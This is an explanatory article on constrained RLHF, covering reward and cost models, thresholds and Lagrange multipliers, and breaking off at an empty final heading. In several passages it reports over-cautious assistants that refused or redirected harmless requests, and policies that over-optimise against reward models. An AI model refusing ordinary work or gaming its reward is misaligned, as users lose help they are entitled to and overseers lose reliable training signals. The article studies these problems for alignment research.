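# Constrained RLHF: optimising one preference objective while enforcing minimum levels on others

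## Ordinary RLHF and its constrained form

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that the second model scores highly. Constrained RLHF is a variant for cases where people want several things from a response. It maximises the scores for one or more preferences, usually helpfulness, and sets a minimum average score for each of the others, usually safety.

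RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as now one component of post-training, the procedures that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Other components teach the model to imitate example answers, or reward it on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. RLHF is used for qualities that are hard to check or quantify, such as tone, tact and knowing when to decline a request.

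### The three steps

After pretraining, a language model only continues text. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplies the right name and then continues with state governors, executive orders and a note on the Gregorian calendar, as a web page might. *Supervised fine-tuning* corrects this by training the model to imitate good answers that people have written to a range of prompts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT and set the pattern for later work, used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage.

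This step produces the *reference policy*, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In this literature, a policy is the language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y|x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$.

Next comes the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, $R(x,y)$. People find it easier to compare two responses than to grade one, so the raw material is comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. To get from pairs to scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

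$$P(y^w \succ y^l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y^w) - R(x,y^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y^w$ is the response that wins the comparison, $y^l$ is the one that loses, and the left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y^w$ to $y^l$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores 1 higher than the other wins about 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 higher wins about 95% of the time.

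Training fits the reward model $R$ to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y^w) - R(x,y^l)\big)$ over the recorded pairs. The loss on a pair is only 0.05 when the preferred response scores 3 points higher than the other, but 3.05 when it scores 3 points lower.

The formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no probability, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues fixed it by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own written answers averaged zero. Fixing the zero point is only a convenience in single-reward RLHF, which maximises one score, but it matters a good deal when setting a *minimum* score, because a minimum of 2 has no meaning until the zero point is fixed.

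The last step is *optimisation*. The model writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. The goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[R(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

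The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of prompts, and $y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)$ means that the policy itself generates the response. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy:

$$\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

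It equals zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the trained policy puts more probability on responses that the reference policy would rarely give. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this difference, and the whole term is called the *KL penalty*.

The penalty is included because a reward model only approximates human judgement. Strong optimisation against the reward model tends to produce responses that it overrates, a failure called over-optimisation. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model nearer to its starting point and leaves it less free to increase its reward. In some runs, the penalty may matter little. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early Anthropic paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set the coefficient at 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

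### What one preference label hides

All of this depends on a labeller's judgement that one response is better than another. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where that judgement is difficult. A user asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while response B gives a complete, well-organised answer. A labeller could correctly rank B higher for helpfulness and A higher for harmlessness. If the labeller can give only one overall ranking, they have to decide for themselves how to resolve the conflict, and the dataset records their ranking but not the reason for it.

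A reward model fitted to overall labels cannot distinguish a severe conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness from an easy choice. Suppose B leads A by 2 points on helpfulness but trails by 3 on harmlessness, and the annotator adds the two. A then wins by 1 point, so under Bradley–Terry annotators choose it about 73% of the time. Now suppose the prompt is a harmless question about gardening, and one response is half a point better on both objectives. That response also leads by 1 point overall, so annotators again choose it about 73% of the time.

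The rule for settling the conflict can also change without the labels recording the change. Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness when they collected training data, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations because those were what the researchers cared about most. The same pair of responses could therefore get opposite labels at the two stages. Dai and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another 61.65% of the time when asked for one overall preference, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. The gap is modest, but it is in the direction one would expect if people were resolving the same conflict in different ways.

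Bai and colleagues had already measured the conflict in reward models. They collected separate comparisons, starting with about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, and found that a reward model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other. This means the two rankings were often opposed rather than merely unrelated, at least on these data, where crowdworkers were deliberately provoking harmful replies in the harmlessness conversations.

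A single score can still be useful. Bai and colleagues also trained reward models on a mixture of both datasets, and these learned to favour help where it was appropriate and polite refusal where it was not, with larger models doing better than smaller ones. But after optimisation, many of their early policies gave exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. They concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough, probably because a flat refusal is easy to learn and scores very well on harmful requests. They partly remedied this by raising the share of helpfulness prompts during training.

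That remedy is indirect. A developer wants to set how harmless the finished model should be, but the remedy sets how many prompts of each kind the model trains on. To set harmlessness directly, the developer first needs to measure it separately from helpfulness. The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, which *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) uses in its simulations, allows this because it records both which response is safer and which is more helpful for each of its roughly 74,000 training examples.

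### The constrained problem

Given a reward model for each objective, the simplest approach is to add the scores together with fixed weights and maximise the sum. This is still single-reward RLHF, since the optimiser works with one number. The drawback is that the weights don't let a developer directly set the level each objective reaches. A developer who weights harmlessness twice as heavily as helpfulness has decided that one point of harmlessness is worth two of helpfulness, but does not know what average harmlessness will result. If it turns out too low, or needlessly high, the developer usually has to change the weight and train again.

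Constrained RLHF lets the developer state the outcome directly. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, write the general problem for any number of objectives. They divide these into a set $\mathcal{S}$ of *optimised objectives*, which training pushes as high as it can, and a set $\mathcal{H}$ of *enforced objectives*, which must reach a minimum. (The literature also speaks of soft and hard objectives.) With the thresholds written out, the problem is

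$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\Big[\sum_{k\in\mathcal{S}} w_k R_k(x,y)\Big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[R_j(x,y)\big] \;\ge\; b_j \quad\text{for every } j\in\mathcal{H}$$

Li and colleagues print the last line with zero on the right-hand side, having already subtracted each threshold from its reward.

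The upper line is the ordinary RLHF goal with a weighted sum in place of the single reward. $R_k$ is the reward model for objective $k$. The weights $w_k$ are non-negative, add up to 1, and set the trade-off between the optimised objectives. The developer still has to choose these weights by hand, for example to balance helpfulness against conciseness if $\mathcal{S}$ contains both. The KL penalty has the same role as before.

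The lower line is new. It sets a threshold $b_j$ for each enforced objective $j$, which is the lowest average score the finished policy may have on that objective. In the most common case, there is one objective to maximise and one to enforce, and the policy should be as helpful as possible without straying too far from the reference policy, while averaging at least $b$ on safety.

A policy gets no credit for exceeding a threshold. If the minimum on harmlessness is 1, a policy that averages 3 has no advantage over one that averages 1, and if it reached 3 by refusing more requests, it is probably less helpful. This is the biggest difference from a weighted sum, in which each further point of harmlessness counts just as much however many the model already has. The difference is relevant to the over-cautious assistants that Bai and colleagues described, because refusals beyond those needed to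 reach the minimum bring no gain if the threshold is set sensibly.

The formula allows minimum levels on objectives other than safety. The simulations in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* set the minimum on helpfulness instead.

Papers on safety often write the requirement with the opposite sign. They use a trained *cost model*, whose score rises with harm, and require the average cost to be at most some limit $\tau$. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses this form. If the cost is the reward with its sign reversed, this is equivalent to requiring an average reward of at least $-\tau$.

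The constraint sets a minimum for the average score over prompts and the policy's responses, not for each response, so good responses can offset bad ones. Suppose one prompt in a hundred asks for something dangerous, and the policy scores −10 on each of these and 1 on everything else. Its average is 0.89, so it satisfies a threshold of 0.5 even though it fails on every dangerous request.

Dai and colleagues began with a stricter condition, under which the cost of *every* response to *every* prompt had to be at most zero. They replaced it with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee something about all possible responses. They also added an adjustable constant to the average cost to control how probable harmful responses are. Tightening the limit pushes the policy towards safer behaviour overall, but it does not guarantee that any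 particular response will meet the original condition.

### Where the formulation comes from

Maximising one thing subject to limits on others is a much older idea than language models. Constrained RLHF descends directly from the *constrained Markov decision process*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a decision-maker moves through a series of states and chooses an action in each. The action brings a reward or a cost and influences which state comes next. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) gave a unified treatment of the case where a single controller has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and minimises one cost while keeping the others within set limits. According to Routledge's contents list, the book has a chapter on controlling the flow and service of a single-server queue, and several other chapters have sections on the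 Lagrangian approach. This approach attaches an adjustable weight to each limit, and most constrained RLHF algorithms still use it.

This carries over to RLHF with little adaptation. The prompt is the state and the response is the action. As Lambert points out, a response in standard RLHF does not determine the next prompt, so the process ends after one step. The long-run totals in a constrained Markov decision process then reduce to the average score of one response, which is the quantity in the lower line of the problem above.

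Two papers made the connection in October 2023, both citing Altman. Dai and colleagues wanted to make a model safer without making it less useful, so they treated harmlessness as a limit on cost. They described their work as the first to combine RLHF with safe reinforcement learning, which trains models under such limits. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) combined several reward models and used thresholds to stop training from pushing any model's score past the point where higher scores stopped meaning better responses.

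Because of this difference in purpose, the term "constrained RLHF" is used somewhat loosely. In some of the methods that Moskovitz and colleagues tried, a threshold is a ceiling or an exact target, not a minimum. They also write ordinary PPO with a KL penalty as a constrained problem, in which the policy maximises reward while its divergence from the pretrained model stays within a limit. By that definition nearly all RLHF is constrained, but only in its distance from the starting model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) uses "Constrained RLHF" to mean RLHF with an extra term of strength $\gamma$ that favours the responses people preferred; setting $\gamma$ to zero gives ordinary RLHF. The problem of Li and colleagues requires a minimum for a separately measured preference, which neither a limit on divergence nor this extra term sets.

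## Choosing the enforced objectives and building a reward model for each

Before training, a developer has to decide which objectives to optimise and which only need to reach a minimum level. The developer should enforce a minimum on an objective if gains elsewhere would not make up for falling below it. For example, explaining chemistry homework clearly does not make up for regularly helping people to build weapons. Objectives such as helpfulness, where any improvement is worth something, should be optimised.

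For some preferences, such as truthfulness, a developer may want to enforce a minimum level and still value every improvement above it. Li and colleagues keep the optimised and enforced objectives separate, but the mathematics allows the same reward model to serve as both, with a weight in the function being maximised and a threshold in a constraint.

### Three ways to assign the roles

Safety work usually optimises helpfulness and sets a minimum on safety, as Dai and colleagues did. The reverse is also possible. Suppose that a developer can choose among four policies with these average scores:

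| Policy | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 5 |

A developer who optimises helpfulness and requires at least 1 on safety gets policy A. One who optimises safety and requires at least 3 on helpfulness gets policy C. Either developer could have got policy B by setting a different threshold (2 on safety, or 6 on helpfulness), so the choice of which objective to optimise doesn't limit which of these policies they can reach. The choice determines which quantity the developer fixes in advance and which objective benefits from later improvements. If better training data adds 2 points of helpfulness to every policy, the first developer still gets A, with helpfulness now at 10 and safety unchanged. The second developer now gets D, which meets the helpfulness minimum after the improvement, so the whole gain goes into safety.

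Optimising safety therefore suits a product that only has to remain usable, and for which every further reduction in harm is worthwhile. It also brings back the incentive behind the over-cautious assistants that Bai and colleagues described. Each extra refusal can still raise the safety score, and only the minimum on helpfulness limits this.

The simulations in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* use this reversed assignment. For each prompt, the policy chose between the two responses in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. On the training data, its average helpfulness score rose from −0.887 to −0.648, almost exactly the required −0.647, while its average safety score rose from −1.900 to −1.603. Both scores could improve because the starting policy was far from the best available compromise, so the experiment shows little about what happens when the two objectives compete. The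 scores also come from the same reward models that guided the optimisation.

The paper's theory concerns a third assignment, in which the two objectives represent different groups of people. The policy maximises the utility of a target population, subject to a minimum average utility for a protected group. For example, a medical assistant might be used mostly by doctors and sometimes by patients. Terse, technical answers would score well with doctors, and a reward model fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons would mostly reflect the doctors' preferences. A minimum on the patients' own reward prevents the policy from giving up their interests entirely for small gains among doctors.

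This assignment has stricter data requirements because, as the paper points out, the developer needs preferences from an identified group and a justified threshold for that group. Safety labels from ordinary annotators describe a second criterion rather than the welfare of a second group. The minimum also applies to the group's average, so some members may still fare badly.

### Separate labels for separate objectives

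All three assignments need a separate score for each objective. Dai and colleagues collected the labels for their scores in two stages. Annotators first judged each response against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, self-harm and animal abuse, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any category. They then ranked the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

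The researchers found in early consultations that crowdworkers could have trouble understanding the separated criteria, so they wrote two guides with explanations and examples. They also tested about 200 candidates against an answer key and kept the 70 who matched at least 90% of it.

These annotators agreed with one another somewhat more often on the separate labels than on a single overall one. The difference was larger when the researchers checked a tenth of the work themselves. They approved at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the overall ones.

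However, the advantage in agreement between annotators may not be general. The two-stage scheme comes from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of more than 330,000 labelled question-and-answer pairs from an overlapping team. Its annotators agreed on 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons, about the same as the 61.65% for the overall label in the other project. They agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a single response was safe. Chance alone would give about 50% in each case, so they were much more consistent about whether a response was safe than about which of two responses was better.

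Ji and colleagues also required the harmlessness ranking to place every safe response above every harmful one. This prevents conflicts between the comparisons and the safe/unsafe labels, which matters when a cost model has to fit both.

### The missing zero point

Comparisons are enough for an optimised objective, but an enforced objective needs something more. Because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, any amount $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the response cancels:

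$$\sigma\big([R(x,y)+f(x)]-[R(x,y')+f(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(R(x,y)-R(x,y')\big)$$

It does not cancel in the average that a threshold tests:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[R(x,y)+f(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(x)\big]$$

Suppose one safety reward model scores two responses to a prompt 0 and 1, and another scores them 5 and 6. Both models predict that annotators will choose the safer response about 73% of the time, so a developer could not determine which model is right from any number of comparisons between the two responses. If the developer then sets a threshold of 2, no policy can meet it under the first model, because even the safer response scores only 1. Every policy meets it under the second model, including one that always gives the more dangerous response.

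An optimised objective does not have this problem, because adding $f(x)$ raises every policy's average reward by the same amount and so doesn't change which policy is best.

More data would not solve the problem. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons a fitted Bradley–Terry model converges to the true reward only up to an additive constant, and setting the threshold requires knowing that constant.

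The offset may differ from prompt to prompt, but the policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives, so the offset shifts the overall average by a single number, $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[f(x)]$. A developer could fix this number by convention, as Ouyang and colleagues did. But the number depends on the mix of prompts, so a threshold that suits one set of prompts may be too lax or too strict for another, even if the policy's behaviour on each kind of prompt stays the same.

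A trained network still returns definite scores, so something other than the comparisons must determine their level. One influence is regularisation, a penalty that developers add to keep a model's scores from growing too large. Dai and colleagues used a small penalty on the squared score in their second and third rounds of training. If a model learned from comparisons alone, such a penalty would tend to centre the scores for each prompt on zero, whether the responses were all harmless or all dangerous. A safety requirement could not then be based on a score of zero, because zero would only mean that a response was typical for its prompt.

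### A cost model with safe and unsafe labels

Dai and colleagues fixed the zero point by training their cost model on the safe/unsafe labels as well as the comparisons. In their harmlessness data, $y^w$ is the *more harmful* of two responses, because a higher cost means more harm. Each response also has a sign $s$, which is $+1$ if annotators labelled it harmful and $-1$ if they labelled it safe. The loss for the cost model $C$ is

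$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y^w)-C(x,y^l)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s^w C(x,y^w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s^l C(x,y^l)\big)\big]$$

The first average is the usual comparison loss. The second is small when harmful responses have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs.

To show that the second part still follows the Bradley–Terry model, the researchers imagined a virtual response $y_0$ to each prompt. It lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, and its cost is zero. Labelling a response harmful then amounts to judging it more harmful than $y_0$, which has probability

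$$P(y\succ y_0\mid x)=\sigma\big(C(x,y)-C(x,y_0)\big)=\sigma\big(C(x,y)\big)$$

Labelling $y$ safe means that $y_0$ is the more harmful of the two, which has probability $\sigma(-C(x,y))$. Each label is therefore a comparison with $y_0$, whose score is known in advance, and nobody has to write $y_0$.

Suppose the scores for the earlier pair of responses are costs, and annotators labelled the first response safe and the second harmful. With costs of 0 and 1, the label terms add up to 1.01. With costs of 5 and 6, they add up to 5.01, nearly all of it from the safe response with a cost of 5. The comparison term is 0.31 in both cases, so a model trained only on comparisons could add 5 to every score without increasing its loss, but the label terms now penalise that shift heavily.

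The labels also let us convert a response's cost into the model's estimate of the probability that it will be labelled harmful. That probability is 50% at a cost of 0 and about 5% at a cost of −3.

The researchers ran the whole procedure three times, collecting new data and training new models in each round. They also trained a pair of unified models on an even mixture of data from all three rounds, and used these for evaluation. On test data, the models reached the following accuracies:

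| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: picks the more helpful response | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model: picks the more harmful response | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model: gives the correct sign | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

The modest accuracies on comparisons are partly due to noisy labels. If two annotators err independently and equally often, the 66.53% agreement on safety implies that each is right about 79% of the time. Even a model that was always right would then match only about 79% of their judgements, so 74–76% is fairly close to the maximum.

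The last row matters most for enforcement because it measures how often the score falls on the correct side of zero. Accuracy fell by 11 percentage points after the first round. From the second round on, the researchers added prompts from their own attempts to provoke harmful answers, and these may be harder to classify. In the later rounds, the sign was wrong for roughly one response in seven.

### Measuring from the reference policy

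Another remedy needs no labels beyond the comparisons. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, require the trained policy to beat the reference policy by a margin $m_j$ on each enforced objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[R_j(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\big[R_j(x,y)\big]\Big]\;\ge\;m_j$$

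Both averages use the same prompts, so any offset $f(x)$ appears in each and cancels in the difference. In the example, suppose the reference policy gives each response half the time and the trained policy gives the safer one 90% of the time. The average rises by 0.4 whether the scores are 0 and 1 (from 0.5 to 0.9) or 5 and 6 (from 5.5 to 5.9).

Huang and colleagues call this form mathematically equivalent to an absolute threshold, whereas *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* describes it as a different constraint. Both are correct. Once someone has chosen a particular reward model, the reference policy has a known average reward under it, and adding the margin to that average gives the absolute threshold. But comparisons can't show whether the reference policy was acceptable to begin with, and the margin form can be used without knowing this.

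A margin over the reference policy measures only relative safety, so a policy can meet it and still be unsafe if the starting point was bad. Alpaca-7B, the model Dai and colleagues started from, gave harmful responses to 53.08% of their evaluation prompts. A developer who requires an improvement over such a model still needs another measurement, such as human review of a sample of responses, to find out how much harm remains. The margin is more informative when the reference policy has a well-known safety record and the developer mainly wants to ensure that further training does not make it less safe.

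### Counting violations

A third solution replaces the learned scale with a yes/no question. Let the cost be 1 if a response shows some forbidden behaviour and 0 if it does not. The average cost is then the probability of the behaviour:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y\text{ violates the rule}\}\big]=P(\text{violation})$$

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recommends such indicators for reinforcement learning generally, because the threshold is then the desired rate of the behaviour and needs little or no tuning. A limit of 0.02 means at most 2% of responses may break the rule. Indicators can also require a behaviour. To make at least 95% of medical answers advise seeing a doctor about certain symptoms, a developer counts the answers that omit the advice and limits them to 5%.

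An indicator also limits how much good responses can offset bad ones in an average. On an open-ended scale, one response with a cost of −10 cancels ten responses with a cost of 1. With an indicator, no response counts for less than zero, so an exemplary response cannot cancel a violation and lowers the average only by adding to the number of responses.

But the measure ignores severity. A mildly insulting reply and working instructions for a bomb each count as one violation, so when a policy is close to its limit, the constraint discourages both equally. A developer can use a separate indicator for each kind of harm, with stricter limits on the more serious kinds. Even an interpretable limit may be impossible for any policy to satisfy. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), which uses indicators, lists the choice of feasible thresholds as an open problem.

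Indicators work best for rules that a program can check, such as a ban on printing telephone numbers. Deciding whether a response is harmful requires judgement, and training involves too many responses for people to judge, so a trained classifier has to do it. The constraint then limits the rate of violations that the classifier flags, and the reliability of that rate depends on the classifier's accuracy.

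### Can comparisons push a safe response over the line?

Of these remedies, the cost model with labels has drawn the most detailed criticism. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that the comparison term in its loss can outweigh the labels. When annotators compare two safe responses, they must mark one as more harmful. The comparison term then pushes that response's cost up, perhaps past zero, even though annotators labelled it safe.

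They support this with a small calculation. One safe response has a fixed cost of −0.9. A second is also safe, but annotators always judge it slightly more harmful than the first. If $N$ comparison terms push its cost $C_2$ up and $K$ label terms push it down, the part of the loss that involves $C_2$ is

$$-N\log\sigma(C_2+0.9)-K\log\sigma(-C_2)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{N}{K}=\sigma(C_2)\big(1+e^{C_2+0.9}\big)$$

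At $C_2=0.1$ the right-hand side is about 2, so the safe response gets a positive cost if comparisons outnumber labels by two to one. A set of $K$ responses has $K$ labels but $K(K-1)/2$ possible comparisons, so five responses are enough to reach that ratio. Pandit and colleagues conclude that the flaw is structural and gets worse as the dataset grows.

The algebra is correct, but the counts do not match the loss in Dai and colleagues' paper. That loss includes a label term for both responses in every comparison, so the second response's safe label is counted again each time that response is compared. For that response, $N$ therefore equals $K$ however many responses there are, and the equation gives $C_2=-0.45$. This is halfway between the safer response's cost and zero, and on the correct side of zero.

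The example also assumes that the safer response's cost stays fixed at −0.9. If training can change both costs, it can set them to −6 and −3, which fits the comparison and both labels almost perfectly. A real network can adjust scores less freely, because changing one also affects others, but the contradiction is not inherent in the data.

The calculation still shows why it is worth checking the relative weights of comparisons and labels when training a cost model this way. These weights are easy to change by accident when writing the code. With the safer response at −0.9, the second response crosses zero once comparisons have more than about 1.7 times the weight of labels. Ji and colleagues print a slightly different loss, which averages the label term over individual responses instead of adding two label terms for each comparison. Read literally, this gives comparisons twice the weight,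 and the same calculation then puts the safe second response at about 0.12, just above zero.

### Trigger words and a model trained on labels alone

The second criticism is that the cost model of Dai and colleagues reacts to alarming words regardless of what the response means. In one example from Pandit and colleagues, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The response says it can't be done without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith, but the older cost model scores it 0.80, classing it as unsafe. In another, the response refuses to explain how to trick people into revealing government data and calls the practice dangerous and unethical. The older model also classes this refusal as unsafe, with a score of 0.70.

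This criticism still applies when the loss includes labels. A network can learn to associate certain words with harm from labels as easily as from comparisons, especially if most of its training prompts try to provoke harmful answers. To learn the distinction, it needs examples with alarming words but harmless responses.

Pandit and colleagues built such a dataset. It has about 3,680 prompts with responses, 2,500 of them for training, and includes many safe responses that contain sensitive terms. Human annotators labelled each response safe or unsafe, counting any information that could help someone do harm as unsafe, whatever the user's apparent intention. The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels, without comparisons. They use its output, a probability between 0 and 1, as the cost.

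This classifier's loss is the label part of the older loss with the comparison part removed. If $h(x,y)$ is the network's raw output, the loss is $-\log\sigma(h)$ for an unsafe response and $-\log\sigma(-h)$ for a safe one, as in the older loss's terms with the signs $s^w$ and $s^l$. The dispute is therefore about whether comparisons add anything useful to the labels, and about which examples to label.

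The new model did much better in the researchers' tests. One test used XSTest, a benchmark of 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. Another used 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF project's test data, after the researchers had retrained their classifier on that project's training data. They also trained language models with each cost model, keeping the rest of the older method unchanged, and had people judge the responses. The prompts came from their own collection and from JailbreakBench, an outside set of 200 prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

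| Test | Cost model of Dai and colleagues | Model trained on labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses recognised, out of 466 | 44 | 444 |
| Unsafe responses recognised, out of 534 | 534 | 526 |
| XSTest score (human judges: 0.89) | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Safe responses after training, own prompts | 64.0% | 75.3% |
| Safe responses after training, JailbreakBench | 57.0% | 71.0% |

The last two rows matter most for constrained RLHF because they show the finished language model's behaviour. WildGuard, a safety classifier from another research group, measured a similar gain on JailbreakBench, from 53.0% to 68.0%. When the researchers also replaced the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty, the share of responses that human judges rated safe on the two sets of prompts rose above 90%.

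The first two rows are hard to reconcile with the earlier results. A model that correctly classifies 44 of 466 safe responses and all 534 unsafe ones has an accuracy of 57.8%, yet Dai and colleagues reported 85.83% for their unified cost model. Different versions of the model or the data might explain the gap, as might a misplaced zero. If every score were too high by the same amount, the model would tend to label safe responses as unsafe, and moving the cut-off would correct most of the mistakes without retraining. The model might instead be over-sensitive to certain words, which would be harder to correct. Testing several cut-offs on the same 1,000 responses would help distinguish these explanations.

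The classifier was 98% accurate on a held-out set of jailbreak responses, but that set had only 48 items. On XSTest, with responses from the language model trained with the new method, the classifier scored 0.96 and the human judges 0.92. The classifier accepted 241 answers to harmless prompts where the judges accepted 225, so its higher score reflects leniency rather than accuracy.

The comparison also involves different starting models. Dai and colleagues built their cost model on LLaMA-7B, a plain pretrained model, while Pandit and colleagues started from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, which had already gone through safety training. The test on Safe RLHF data removes the difference in training examples but not the difference in starting model, so the advantage cannot be attributed to the missing comparisons alone.

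Evidence from the earlier project supports the opposite conclusion. Ji and colleagues trained one language model with the usual cost model, which learns from comparisons and labels, and two others with costs from a set of 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm. When GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of Alpaca-7B, the model trained with the usual cost model won 82.57% of the time on harmlessness and 85.57% on helpfulness. The better of the two classifier versions won 64.50% and 74.00%. One likely reason is that comparisons rank responses even when both are safe or both are harmful, so a policy gains by moving from a very harmful response to a slightly harmful one, whereas a confident classifier gives both almost the same cost. But an average or maximum over 14 categories is also a cruder signal than one direct judgement of safety, so this experiment does not settle the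 matter either.

A developer could combine the two approaches by keeping the comparisons for their information about severity, giving the labels enough weight to keep the zero point fixed, and adding labelled examples of harmless responses that contain alarming words. None of these experiments trained that combination and the alternatives from the same starting model, which would be the fairest test.

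Whichever cost model a developer uses, its errors carry over into the constraint. Even the classifier trained on labels alone marked 22 of the 466 safe responses (4.7%) as unsafe. On similar responses, a policy that never caused harm would appear to break the rule about 4.7% of the time, and could satisfy a 1% limit only by learning to avoid safe answers that the classifier marks as unsafe.

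## Setting thresholds that are useful and attainable

A useful threshold is strict enough that training on helpfulness alone would not meet it, but not so strict that no policy can.

Suppose that a prompt has two possible responses. The safe one scores 1 on safety and 0 on helpfulness, and the unsafe one scores 0 on safety and 2 on helpfulness. The reference policy gives each half the time, and $\beta$ is 1. If the trained policy gives the safe response with probability $p$, its average safety score is also $p$, and its helpfulness minus the KL penalty is

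$$V(p)=2(1-p)-\big[p\ln 2p+(1-p)\ln 2(1-p)\big]$$

With no threshold, the best policy has $p\approx 0.12$, so a safety threshold below 0.12 changes nothing. A threshold above 1 is out of reach. In between, the best policy meets the threshold $b$ exactly, and raising $b$ lowers $V$ at the rate

$$-V'(b)=2+\ln\frac{b}{1-b}$$

Each enforced objective has an adjustable weight $\lambda$, called its multiplier, which rises while the average score is below the threshold and falls while it is above. At its correct value, the multiplier equals the rate at which the best achievable score on the main objective falls as the threshold rises. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), which applies thresholds while a trained model generates text, interprets multipliers the same way.

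| Safety threshold | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 4.2 |
| 0.99 | 6.6 |
| 1.00 | no finite value |
| 1.10 | no policy meets the threshold |

A developer can use the multiplier to revise a threshold after a trial run. A multiplier of zero means the threshold had no effect. If the multiplier is 4.2, raising the minimum from 0.90 to 0.91 would lower $V$ by about 0.04 points, and the developer can decide whether the extra safety is worth that reduction.

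### Boundaries, rates and shares

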